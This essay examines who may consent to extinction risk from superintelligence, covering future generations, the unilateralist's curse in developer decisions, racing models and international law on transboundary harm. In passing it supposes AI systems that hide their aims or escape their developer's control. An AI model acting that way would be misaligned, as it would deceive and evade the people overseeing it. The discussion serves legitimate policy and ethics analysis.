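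Their main evidence is that different people keep inventing the same things. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish, whose civilizations had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, both had irrigation, currency and the concept of zero.

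Barnett and colleagues also try to explain the apparent exceptions. The United States could almost abandon nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job, and human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They think attempts to prevent a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage will fail, as they did with nuclear weapons. They concede that people may be able to delay or regulate such a technology, but not forgo it entirely.

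That concession matters, because a delay could give researchers time to make AI safer. The nuclear weapons example is also less one-sided than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Several countries built them, but far more did not, including some that probably could have. And their conclusion is about machines replacing human workers in every job. Even if that is bound to happen eventually, it doesn't follow that anyone has to build a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone, or build it this decade.

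Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects total determinism and argues that people can steer which technologies arrive first. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, admits that humanity is not very coordinated now but thinks it is becoming more so, and that a civilization acting with intent could choose its path. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, is suspicious of technologists who describe superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. His suspicion is reasonable, and Mechanize ends its essay by advertising for engineers, but a prediction can be true even if the people making it profit from it.

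Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) makes a more practical version of the argument. It notes that more than 30,000 people signed a letter in 2023 asking for a six-month pause, but that the leading laboratories carried on. Mindplex expects that if Western countries banned superintelligence, the work would move to China, rogue states and criminals.

Anthropic's decision to delay its next model in November 2026 is a small test of these claims. If developers had no choice, a company in a close race would slow down only when something forced it to. By Amodei's account, no incident forced the delay. Anthropic was therefore choosing when to train its next model, and presumably had been all along.

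The delay is much weaker evidence that one company can change what happens to the world. Anthropic committed to at least six weeks, but Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The delay was also short enough for Anthropic to hope to keep its competitive position. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that stopped for two years would probably fall behind, and the delay doesn't show whether Anthropic would accept that.

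A developer needs permission for its own actions, and it controls those even if Barnett and colleagues are right that no single developer can prevent superintelligence. A man in a riot may know that the crowd will empty a shop whether or not he joins in, but he still decides whether to carry off a television. Barnett and colleagues themselves describe the decision as a choice between hastening the revolution themselves and waiting for others to start it. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, so Anthropic can't also claim that it has no choice.

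## Who can speak for future generations

Even if everyone alive agreed to a risk of extinction, they would also be deciding for people not yet born, who cannot consent, vote or sue. A three-year-old can't do these things either, but she can grow up and object to what her parents' generation did. If everyone dies, later generations will never exist to object.

A girl born in 2032 who dies in an AI catastrophe in 2040 loses her life just as her parents do, and whoever runs the system that kills her wrongs her in the same way. It isn't obvious that an AI company would also wrong the children she would have had, because a couple who use contraception don't wrong the children they never have.

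### Whether anyone can wrong people who never exist

The philosopher Derek Parfit explored a related puzzle in the 1980s, the non-identity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* sets out the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm. If their parents had conceived a month later, they would almost certainly have had a different child.
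2. Large decisions change who meets whom and when couples conceive. Parfit asked how many people could claim that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.
3. A large decision today therefore affects which people exist in the distant future, as well as how well they live.
4. Many people believe that a choice can be wrong only if it is bad for someone who does or will exist. Philosophers call this the person-affecting intuition.
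5. If that is right, a choice that makes the distant future much worse wrongs nobody living then, provided their lives are worth living. Without that choice, they would not have existed at all.

Parfit imagined a community that uses up its natural resources. People live slightly better for two centuries, and then the quality of life falls far below what it would have been. The people who suffer can't say that the community made them worse off, because if it had conserved its resources, they would never have been born and other people would have lived instead. Parfit thought the community still had a moral reason to conserve, but it is difficult to explain what that reason is.

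Extinction makes the puzzle harder because it leaves no later people. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatize them psychologically. As a contractualist, she accepts only the last two. She argues that people who never exist bear no burden, so they have no complaint that anyone could make on their behalf.

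The puzzle also applies to the argument for building superintelligence for the sake of future generations. Suppose governments pause AI development for 20 years, and in 2150 a man dies of a disease that superintelligence would have cured. Without the pause, his parents would probably never have conceived him, so he can't complain that the pause made his life worse.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) think contractualists can take more account of the unborn. They build on a late paper by Parfit, who argued that coming into existence can be good for a person even though never existing would not have been worse for her. A woman with a happy life has received a benefit that would not have existed if nobody had created her, and Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that this could give her a claim.

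One objection to the idea that possible people have claims to be created is that a couple who stopped at two children would be wronging the third and fourth they could have had. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that the claims of people who already exist can take priority over claims to be created. They concede that their arguments would not force a contractualist to change her mind, so it remains open whether the unborn have claims at all.

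### Reasons to keep humanity going

Extinction could still be terrible without wronging the people it prevents from existing. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that many people think extinction would be a catastrophic tragedy, but they agree less on why.

The simplest explanation is that happy lives make the world better, whoever lives them. The philosopher Hilary Greaves uses 10<sup>16</sup> future people as a fairly conservative estimate. Raising the chance of imminent extinction by one in ten million would then mean a billion fewer lives in expectation, which she compares to an event that kills 10% of the population over the next century. By the same arithmetic, a 2% risk would mean 200 trillion fewer lives, about 25,000 times the number of people alive today.

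This explanation avoids the non-identity problem because it doesn't depend on who the future people are. But if only the total counts, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose members all flourish. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. The philosopher Owen Clifton, in an abstract published by Queen's University, adds that a dystopia may contain more total happiness than a utopia, yet losing a dystopian future does not seem nearly as terrible as losing a utopian one.

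Samuel Scheffler's 2018 book *Why Worry About Future Generations?* starts with what living people already care about. Scheffler argues that much of what people do would lose its value if humanity were about to end. For example, a historian who spends years cataloguing letters expects somebody to read them after her death. People also love humanity and want things like music and friendship to continue. Scheffler sees a kind of reciprocity between generations, since future people depend on the living for their existence and the living depend on future people for the value of their own work.

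Greaves, who reviewed the book, finds parts of this unsatisfying. If the historian's reason is that she feels better about her own work, it would be "somewhat grotesque" to give that feeling much weight beside the happiness of quadrillions of people. If her reason is that future people matter, Scheffler has mostly returned to the explanation he wanted to replace. His reasons do help in deciding who may accept a risk, because the people who have them can speak for themselves. The historian can object that an AI company is endangering the purpose of her work. But if she decided she didn't mind, this objection would disappear.

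Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, compares the case for creating more happy lives with the view that humanity is valuable for its own sake and that people should respond by sustaining it. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, uses the analogy that someone who treasures a forest will replace the trees that die but needn't cover the whole country in trees. Similarly, people could have a duty to sustain humanity without a duty to have as many children as possible.

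Beard and Kaczmarek have also argued that the living have obligations to the past. Earlier generations planted, built and sometimes died for a future they would never see, and their descendants received the benefits. If that is right, each generation is looking after something it didn't create and doesn't own.

These reasons give someone grounds to defend humanity's future without representing any particular future person. But the fact that future people have raised no objection doesn't give anyone permission to destroy that future.

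### The case for going ahead on their behalf

People who want to stop AI development can argue that future generations need their ancestors to survive, while those who want to continue can argue that future generations need the medicine, knowledge and wealth that superintelligence might bring. Those who want to continue can add that these benefits could far exceed anything superintelligence offers people now alive, and they might even conclude that humanity should hurry.

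Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* concludes that safety matters much more than speed, even though stars burn up energy during any delay that could have supported vast numbers of people. Those resources will last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years would waste less than 1% of them. Bostrom calculated that reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify an even longer delay. In his 2026 model, which counts only people now alive, the best choice is often to wait a few years at most. Counting future people therefore strengthens the case for patience, as long as waiting makes the launch safer.

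Waiting could also be dangerous. A nuclear war might destroy civilization first, or a temporary ban might become permanent. Bostrom classes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) points out that this definition would include a future in which people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. A developer could use it to claim that going ahead would rescue future generations.

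Natural disasters give developers little reason to hurry. Cremer and Kemp cite a best guess that the risk of extinction from natural causes is 0 to 0.05% per century. Even at the upper figure, the natural risk would take about 4,000 years to add up to a single 2% risk from AI. Engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers are probably a better argument for speed, but their probabilities are much harder to estimate.

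Amodei and his critics can therefore both claim to speak for future people, who can't tell either side that it has misunderstood what they want. Union members, by contrast, can complain or vote their leader out if she misrepresents them.

### Who defines humanity's long-term interest

Cremer and Kemp object that a small, unrepresentative group has defined what is in future generations' interest. They trace the most influential work on existential risk to total utilitarianism, transhumanism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarians want as much well-being in the universe as possible, and transhumanists value the chance to become something beyond human. Strong longtermists hold that, in at least some situations, the best choice is the one with the best expected effects on the far future.

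Cremer and Kemp think few people hold all three beliefs. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Of 760 members of a transhumanist association surveyed in 2007, 90% were men. Researchers in the field work mostly in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors fund much of their work. Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to deliberate on and approve policies to reduce extinction risk, because those citizens will bear the consequences.

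Cremer and Kemp accept that an unusual view can be correct, but they argue that relying on a single such view is risky when nobody knows which moral theory is right. People can also oppose extinction without holding these three beliefs. Finneron-Burns, for example, doesn't think the unborn have a claim to exist, but she considers it wrong to inflict pain and death on everyone alive.

A citizens' assembly would be more representative than a group of philosophers in Oxford, but it would still have no members from future generations. Its members might vote for faster cures for themselves and leave the danger to their descendants. Cremer and Kemp expect citizens to be more cautious than their governments, citing public opposition to the use of nuclear weapons and support for action on climate change. They may be right, in which case future generations would be safer with the public than with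 a company, though the public would still be choosing for them.

People even disagree about who counts as a future generation. Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life originating on Earth, and the philosopher Toby Ord would include any new moral agents that humans create. Under either definition, a civilization of machines might count as humanity's future. The philosopher Derek Shiller goes further, arguing that "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" so that artificial beings can have the resources, assuming they would live far better lives than humans.

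Torres, who called the race to build superintelligence tyrannical, warns that such definitions hide a deep disagreement. Two people may both say they want to prevent human extinction, even though one would be content for machines to replace all human beings. Finneron-Burns would count that replacement as the end of humanity. She takes humanity to consist of human beings with reason, culture and flourishing lives, partly because people feel a kinship with their own species. If a developer may treat machines as its descendants, it could accept the death of every human being and still claim to have served future generations.

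### Offices and courts

Several governments have tried to give future generations a representative, usually with the environment in mind.

Wales created a Future Generations Commissioner in a 2015 law. The commissioner advises public bodies, reviews how well they consider the long term and makes recommendations, but cannot veto their decisions. Public bodies must take reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless they have a good reason not to or choose another way to meet the aim. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new stretch of motorway near Newport, and the Welsh First Minister cancelled it in 2019. He cited its cost and the environmental damage, so Howe may have influenced the decision but was not solely responsible for it.

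Hungary's ombudsman for future generations had stronger powers. Sándor Fülöp, who took office in 2008, could investigate complaints, comment on bills, take part in court cases and call on polluters to stop. He opposed a straw-burning power station planned for the Tokaj wine region, a World Heritage site. The plant was never built, though others opposed it too. Parliament ended the office's independence with effect from 2012 and gave its work, with weaker powers, to a deputy of the general human rights ombudsman.

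Israel's parliament set up a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 under Shlomo Shoham, a former judge. He could demand information from public bodies and comment on bills, and parliamentary committees had to give him time to do so. He could therefore threaten to delay bills, which gave politicians a reason to negotiate. Such bargaining leaves little record, so it is hard to credit the commission with any particular law. Parliament did not replace Shoham when his term ended in 2006, amid complaints about the commission's cost and interference, and it abolished the commission in 2010.

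Within about five years, the Hungarian office lost its independence and the Israeli office lost its only commissioner. Politicians who answered to living voters had created both offices and could abolish them when they became inconvenient.

As of August 2026, the United Nations had not appointed a special envoy for future generations. In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Declaration on Future Generations, which *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026) describes as the first intergovernmental agreement to formally recognize the interests of people not yet born. Member states took note of a proposal for an envoy who would argue for long-term thinking across the organization, but in June 2025 the budget committee declined to fund the post. The United Nations' official progress page, *Paragraph 32(a)*, describes the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of reforms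 and the organization's finances. The General Assembly will review the declaration in 2028.

The European Commission has moved faster, adopting a strategy on fairness between generations in March 2026 under a named commissioner. It also added to its formal policymaking rules a check on how major proposals affect young people, who share many interests with the unborn but can already speak for themselves.

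Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled similarly in March 2021, finding the country's climate law partly unconstitutional because it left too much of the work of cutting emissions until after 2030. Young people had argued that they would later face drastic restrictions on their freedom as a result. Parliament responded within months by raising its 2030 target for cutting emissions from 55% to 65% below 1990 levels and bringing forward the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. In 2024 it loosened the yearly targets for individual sectors but kept the overall goals.

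The German constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations, but the judges said that people not yet born have no individual rights to enforce. The young people won by relying on their own rights. A teenager could similarly object to extinction risk without representing anyone else, because she expects to be alive when the danger arrives.

### Playing the part of a future person

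In Japan, the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues have developed Future Design, in which some participants in a discussion speak for a later generation.

Yoshio Kamijo, Saijo and colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory experiment published in 2017. They put people in groups of three, and each group stood for one generation in a sequence. A group could take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen to share among its members. If it took the larger sum, both of the next group's options fell by 900 yen. In some groups, the researchers asked one member to represent future generations. About 60% of those groups chose the smaller, sustainable sum, compared with 28% of groups without a representative.

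In 2015, residents of Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, discussed plans for 2060. Some groups planned from the present, while others imagined that they were already living in 2060. The first groups concentrated on existing problems, such as care for older people, while the second were more willing to propose difficult projects that would take decades.

Giving people this role evidently changes what they choose, at least when the sacrifice is modest, but it doesn't guarantee that they choose what the real residents of 2060 would want. The role is also poorly suited to questions about extinction, because someone who plays a resident of Yahaba in 2060 assumes that the town still has residents. She can complain about its water pipes, but her role doesn't cover a future in which nobody survived.

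### Whether a representative could say yes

None of these representatives can permit a dangerous activity. They can advise, investigate, delay or object, and a court can strike down a law. A parliament could create an office to give permission on behalf of future generations, but such permission probably would not authorize anything.

The best argument that a representative could accept AI risk on behalf of future generations comes from guardianship. Parents can agree to dangerous heart surgery for a baby who would probably die without it, but they can't stake the baby's life on a bet that would make them rich. By the same standard, a representative might accept an AI system that lowered the total risk of extinction, and one who always refused would serve future generations badly.

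Parents who accept a risk for their baby are acting for a particular person, and a court can review their decision. A representative of the unborn would act for whoever comes into existence, and different decisions would bring different people into existence. The living would appoint this representative, and they might want the benefits of AI for themselves. The representative would also rely on the same disputed forecasts as everybody else, and could not undo a mistaken acceptance of the risk.

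A representative could reasonably advise that a risk is in future people's interests, and a developer could use that advice to help justify going ahead. The advice would be much harder to describe as permission, because unborn people never authorized anyone to give permission for them, and living people can't delegate a power they don't have. A representative needs far less authority to object to the risk, just as an unelected government has a better claim to refuse the risk for its people than to accept it.

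## A simple model of several developers deciding alone

Since no one can yet give permission on behalf of everyone alive, let alone the unborn, each developer decides for itself whether its next system is safe enough. That would be dangerous even if every developer were careful and wanted only what was best for humanity, because a harmful system will be released if just one of them mistakenly judges it safe.

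Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England in 1859. Plenty of other people could have done this but hadn't. Austin reportedly said that "the introduction of a few rabbits could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses his rabbits as an example of the unilateralist's curse. If any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about it, and that person tends to be too optimistic. Auctions have the same problem, since the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

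### One mistake is enough

In the model, each of *N* developers estimates how good or bad releasing a certain system would be for the world. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error, and a developer releases the system if its estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is negative, so that nobody should release the system, and let *p* be the probability that a developer's error is large enough to make it look beneficial.

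- A given developer correctly holds back with probability 1 − *p*.
- If the errors are independent, all *N* developers hold back with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.
- At least one developer therefore releases the system with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If each developer has a 10% chance of misjudging the system, the chance of a release is 10% with one developer, 41% with five and 65% with ten. The chance rises because more developers could make the mistake, not because any of them has become more careless or selfish.

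The more harmful a project is, the less likely anyone is to mistake it for a good one. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, the harm is as large as a typical error in judging the project's value, and with four people deciding, the chance of a mistaken release is about one half. If the harm were twice as large, the chance would be about 9%. Extinction could hardly be more harmful, but developers could still misjudge a project that risks it, because they have to judge how likely extinction is, and published estimates of that run from well below 1% to over 99%.

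### What a vote changes

Suppose the same five developers agree to release a system only if most of them think it is beneficial. A harmful system now gets through only if at least three of them misjudge it, which has a probability of

10*p*<sup>3</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup> + 5*p*<sup>4</sup>(1 − *p*) + *p*<sup>5</sup>.

At *p* = 10%, this comes to 0.86%, compared with 41% when each developer decides alone.

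Stricter rules let through even fewer harmful systems but block more good ones. The table assumes that each developer also has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good system.

| Approvals needed from five developers | Chance that a harmful system goes ahead | Chance that a good system is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four | 0.05% | 8% |
| Five | 0.001% | 41% |

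Requiring unanimity produces the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic developer decides. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Only one giantess refuses, so Baldr stays dead.

In a large group, requiring unanimity would block most good projects. If each of the 193 member states of the United Nations had a 90% chance of correctly approving a good project, all of them would approve it with probability 0.9<sup>193</sup>, or about 1 in 680 million. Even if each state were right 99% of the time, the project would pass only about 14% of the time. Giving everyone a veto is also morally doubtful, because one person could then block a ban. Under a two-thirds rule, the same 193 states would almost never reject a good project or approve a bad one,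 as long as their errors were independent.

The best rule depends on how much worse it is to release a harmful system than to block a good one. Suppose harmful and good systems are equally common among the proposals. If releasing a harmful system is 100 times as bad, requiring four approvals out of five does the least damage on average. If it is 10,000 times as bad, requiring all five is better. A simple majority is probably too lenient for a decision about extinction risk, because a group can reconsider a refusal but cannot undo an extinction.

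### Risks that add up

The same formula applies to one developer that takes a risk repeatedly, as in Häggström's warning about accepting a 2% risk with each release. Over 35 independent releases, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.98<sup>35</sup>, or about 51%. Someone whose Faust parameter is 2% would have to limit the risk of each release to about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700, to keep the total at 2%.

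Monthly risks add up in the same way, so a low monthly limit can sound much safer than it is. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the AI Futures Project has suggested capping the extinction risk that each company may impose, for example at 1% a month. One company that stayed at that cap for a year would impose a risk of about 11%, and three such companies would together impose about 30%. The cap could still be a large improvement on having no limit.

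These totals assume that the risk from each release is independent of the others. If the danger instead depends on a single unknown fact, such as whether a common training method produces systems that hide their aims, the total could be much lower than 51%. Surviving ten releases would then be some evidence that the next is safe, but weak evidence if the next system were much more capable than the others.

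Voting reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If developers proposed 35 different harmful systems and each needed three of five votes to be approved, the chance of approving at least one would still be about 26%.

### Firms that keep the gain

Real companies also want to make money. Let *G* be the total gain to everyone if a system works, *L* the total loss if it causes a catastrophe, and *x* the probability of catastrophe. Taking the risk benefits people on average if (1 − *x*)*G* is greater than *xL*, which means that

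*x* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

Now suppose a firm receives a share *a* of the gain and bears a share *b* of the loss. The risk is worth taking for the firm if

*x* < *aG* / (*aG* + *bL*).

The two limits are the same only if *a* equals *b*. For example, if the loss is 49 times the gain, the highest risk acceptable to everyone is 2%. A firm that keeps 10% of the gain and bears 1% of the loss would accept a risk of up to 17%. Its executives would die in an extinction too, which may make them more careful, but their deaths would be a tiny share of what everyone would lose.

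*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models a similar blind spot among investors, who account for the chance of a disaster that hits everyone but not for how much their own investment adds to that chance. Total investment in AI may then be too high, although Pinter also gives an example with two industries in which investment in one is too low.

Competition can make a firm even less cautious. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two rivals who are each about to deploy a very powerful system. Let π be the probability that the system is safe, *V* the prize for deploying first, *D* the loss each rival suffers in a catastrophe and *I* the cost of deploying. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

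- for the rival who goes first, π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*;
- for the rival who waits, −(1 − π)*D*.

The loss from a catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels out. A developer gains by going first whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however bad the catastrophe would be.

Good intentions can make this worse. A developer that thinks its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's sees a further advantage in going first, equal to *D* multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities. So the more it fears a catastrophe, the more reason it has to hurry. Amodei's case for keeping a careful company at the front has something of this structure. The physicist Joseph Rotblat reasoned similarly in 1939. He had decided to tell no one that a uranium chain reaction might make an enormously powerful bomb, but changed his mind when war broke out because he thought the Germans were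 probably working on one. According to Bostrom and colleagues, his decision led to Britain's bomb project, and he later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

Tan's result assumes that each developer's rival will deploy regardless of what that developer does. If waiting persuaded the rival to wait as well, the loss would no longer cancel out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximizing firms and finds that when the danger is high enough, it can be stable for both to go slowly but not for both to race. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can be stable. A shared danger can therefore restrain competitors, but only if each firm's restraint affects what the other does.

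*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model of three laboratories to examine how much one company's restraint could achieve as AI goes from automating the engineering of AI systems to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each laboratory takes into account only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The numbers are a scenario, not a forecast.

| What the laboratories do | Chance of catastrophe |
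|---|---|
| All three race | 75% |
| One slows to the pace of the common rule and the others respond | 57% |
| All three follow a common rule | 6% |

The common rule in Gan's model maximizes the laboratories' joint payoff and ignores losses to anyone else. So even laboratories that didn't care about the public would prefer it to racing, if they could bind one another to it. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on the speed of AI development. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, though its audits could make development safer.

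### Shared errors and learning from others

Developers read the same research, hire from the same small group of people and use similar tests, so their errors are probably not independent. If all five developers share a single judgment half the time and judge independently otherwise, the chance that at least one wrongly releases a harmful system falls from 41% to about 25%, but the chance that a majority is wrong rises from under 1% to about 5%. Shared errors therefore make it less dangerous to let developers decide alone, but they also make a majority vote less reliable.

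Developers can also learn from one another's restraint. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a scientist deciding whether to publish a possibly dangerous paper that several colleagues could also publish. Her choice matters only if none of them would publish it, presumably because they all think publishing is a bad idea, so she should doubt her own judgment. But if her colleagues reason the same way, she can learn little from their restraint, because they might hold back even if they think publishing is a good idea.

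The essay's solution is for each scientist who favours publication to publish only some of the time. With 15 scientists who are each right 75% of the time, the best frequency is about 15%. A dangerous paper would then come out about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they all followed their own judgment. If the scientists instead talked to one another and took a majority vote, the figure would fall below 2%.

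People in a race may copy their rivals' unsafe choices. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired more than 300 people in a game where unsafe choices brought faster progress but a higher chance of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and when they had fallen behind. The setback affected only the player who took the risk, so the experiment shows how people respond to competition but not how they treat a danger to everyone.

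### When acting alone is right

Some of the most admired people in history acted alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* mentions Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis. Bostrom and colleagues accept that deferring to the majority might have done more harm than good in the past. They suggest that people remember the successes of those who acted alone better than their failures, and that societies may have pushed people to conform so strongly that some defiance was useful.

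Institutions can also catch an individual's mistakes. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that might have side effects. She should pass it on for testing even if she is probably too optimistic, because later trials exist to find such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he put future AI in all three groups. That judgment seems right ten years later, since American developers still largely regulate themselves. Tubman and Schindler also acted to rescue people from danger, whereas a developer who releases a system against the advice of its peers may endanger everyone.

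### Different values and different voters

The model assumes that a system has one true value, which developers estimate more or less accurately. But two developers could agree on the probability of extinction and still disagree about whether to accept it. The economist Charles Jones calculated how much risk people would take for the growth that AI might bring. If they have logarithmic utility, a common assumption about how much people value extra consumption, they would accept a 1-in-3 chance of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls faster than that as people get richer, they would accept 2% or less. A vote between people with these different preferences would decide whose values prevail, rather than correct a mistake about the facts.

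It therefore matters who votes. Bostrom and colleagues mostly consider a vote among those able to carry out the project, partly because those people are easy to identify. They point out that this excludes people who could have developed the ability but chose not to because they thought the project was a bad idea. In AI, it would exclude a researcher who refused to join a frontier developer because she considered superintelligence too dangerous. The remaining voters would probably be too optimistic on average.

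Bostrom and colleagues also raise the possibility of including everyone the project would affect, but leave the question open. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of their paper, notes that outsiders may lack information that nobody can safely give them. For example, nobody could safely show voters the instructions for a deadly virus before a vote on whether to publish them.

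In this model, a group of developers gets the right answer more often by pooling judgments than by letting each developer decide alone, but that does not establish whether the group is entitled to decide.

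## Whether one national government can accept the risk for foreigners

Unlike a group of developers, an elected government can claim to act for the people of its own country, but not for foreigners. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if an American president approved a project that might kill everyone, the other 96% would have had no part in electing that president.

Citizens can authorize a government to act for them, but they can't give it rights over other people that they lack themselves. If a tennis club's members vote to let their committee burn rubbish, the committee still has no permission to fill the neighbours' gardens with smoke.

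Governments often affect foreigners without asking them. When a central bank raises interest rates, people abroad may lose their jobs, but few would say the bank needed their consent. Exposing foreigners to a serious danger of death is different, for the same reason that burning down a rival's shop is different from taking its customers.

### The case for acting alone

A government has a duty to protect its citizens and may believe that a rival will build superintelligence regardless. In September 2026 Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

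An advantage for the United States gives a farmer in Kenya no reason to accept the danger from an American AI system, but a reduction in her own risk might. Suppose that if the United States holds back, another country will build a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone. If the United States builds its own system, the other country will stop, but the American system will have a 10% chance of killing everyone. The American project would then halve the farmer's risk, and she might well prefer it.

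The argument depends on both assumptions. If the other country carries on anyway and the two risks are independent, the total risk rises to 28%. If there were only a 40% chance that the other country would build its system, holding back would carry a risk of 8%, less than the American project's 10%. The government making these estimates wants to go ahead, and so does its rival.

Self-defence doesn't give a government this authority either. The right to fight off an attacker doesn't include endangering bystanders, for example by throwing a grenade at him in a crowded station. The United Nations Charter recognizes a right of self-defence against armed attack, and a rival's research project isn't an armed attack. A government that sincerely feared its rival's project would also have reason to offer a mutual halt before starting its own.

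### What states owe one another

International law already limits the danger that a state may create for its neighbours. In the early 20th century, a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, released fumes that drifted across the border and damaged farms in Washington State. Canada and the United States took the dispute to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal ruled that no state may allow fumes from its territory to cause serious injury in another, if there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. It also ordered limits on the smelter.

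The Trail tribunal was dealing with damage that had already happened. The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, drew up articles on preventing transboundary harm, which is damage caused in one state by activities in another. For an AI training run in the United States, they would work roughly like this:

1. The government finds out whether the training run carries a risk of significant harm abroad.
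2. If it does, the developer needs the government's permission before starting.
3. The government bases its decision on an assessment of the possible harm to people, property and the environment in other states. The developer may carry out the assessment, but an authority chosen by the government has to evaluate it.
4. If the assessment confirms the risk, the government notifies the states likely to be affected and sends them the technical information. It then waits up to six months for their replies before deciding.
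5. If any of those states asks for consultations, the government discusses in good faith how to prevent the harm or reduce the risk.
6. If they can't agree, the government may still approve the project, but it must take the other states' interests into account.

An extinction risk would affect every state, so the United States would have to notify all of them. Six months is also a long time in the race between AI companies.

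These steps would be a large change from current American practice, but they would not amount to consent. The Commission deliberately gave affected states no veto, because the activities in question were lawful and often mattered to a country's economy. Kenya would have a right to be warned and heard, but the United States could then go ahead over its objection.

The articles are not a treaty. Their former special rapporteur recalls that the General Assembly "took note" of them (Pemmaraju 2023, in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*). The International Law Commission's page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on them.

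Some of the same duties bind states anyway, as customary law. In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that every state must use the means at its disposal to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the global climate. The duty is one of due diligence, so a state can comply and still fail to prevent the harm. But it must take more care when the harm is more likely and more serious.

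### What is unsettled about AI

The International Law Commission's articles cover only harm that results from an activity's "physical consequences", and it is unclear whether harm from a training run qualifies. In the Commission's example of stockpiled weapons, the articles cover the danger of an accidental explosion, which comes from the explosives themselves, but not the danger that somebody will decide to fire the weapons. By analogy, they might cover an AI system that escapes its developer's control but not one that a terrorist uses to design a virus. A government could also object that a data centre, unlike a warehouse full of explosives, contains nothing physically dangerous.

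A low probability of disaster does not by itself exclude an activity from the articles, which expressly include a "low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". Under the articles, risk depends on what a properly informed observer knew or should have known, so a government can't escape its duties by failing to investigate. But informed observers disagree about the risk from AI, and the articles do not specify how low a probability is too low to count.

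The ICJ judges also held that a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". Hubinger's estimate and Anthropic's warning to its investors look like plausible indications. Still, the judges were considering climate change, where they could rely on a scientific consensus that doesn't exist for extinction by AI.

A state's responsibility changes little when private companies do the work. A private company ran the Trail smelter, and under the 2025 opinion a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate companies under its jurisdiction. Courts have developed the customary duty for the environment, and whether it extends to software that might kill people remains an open question.

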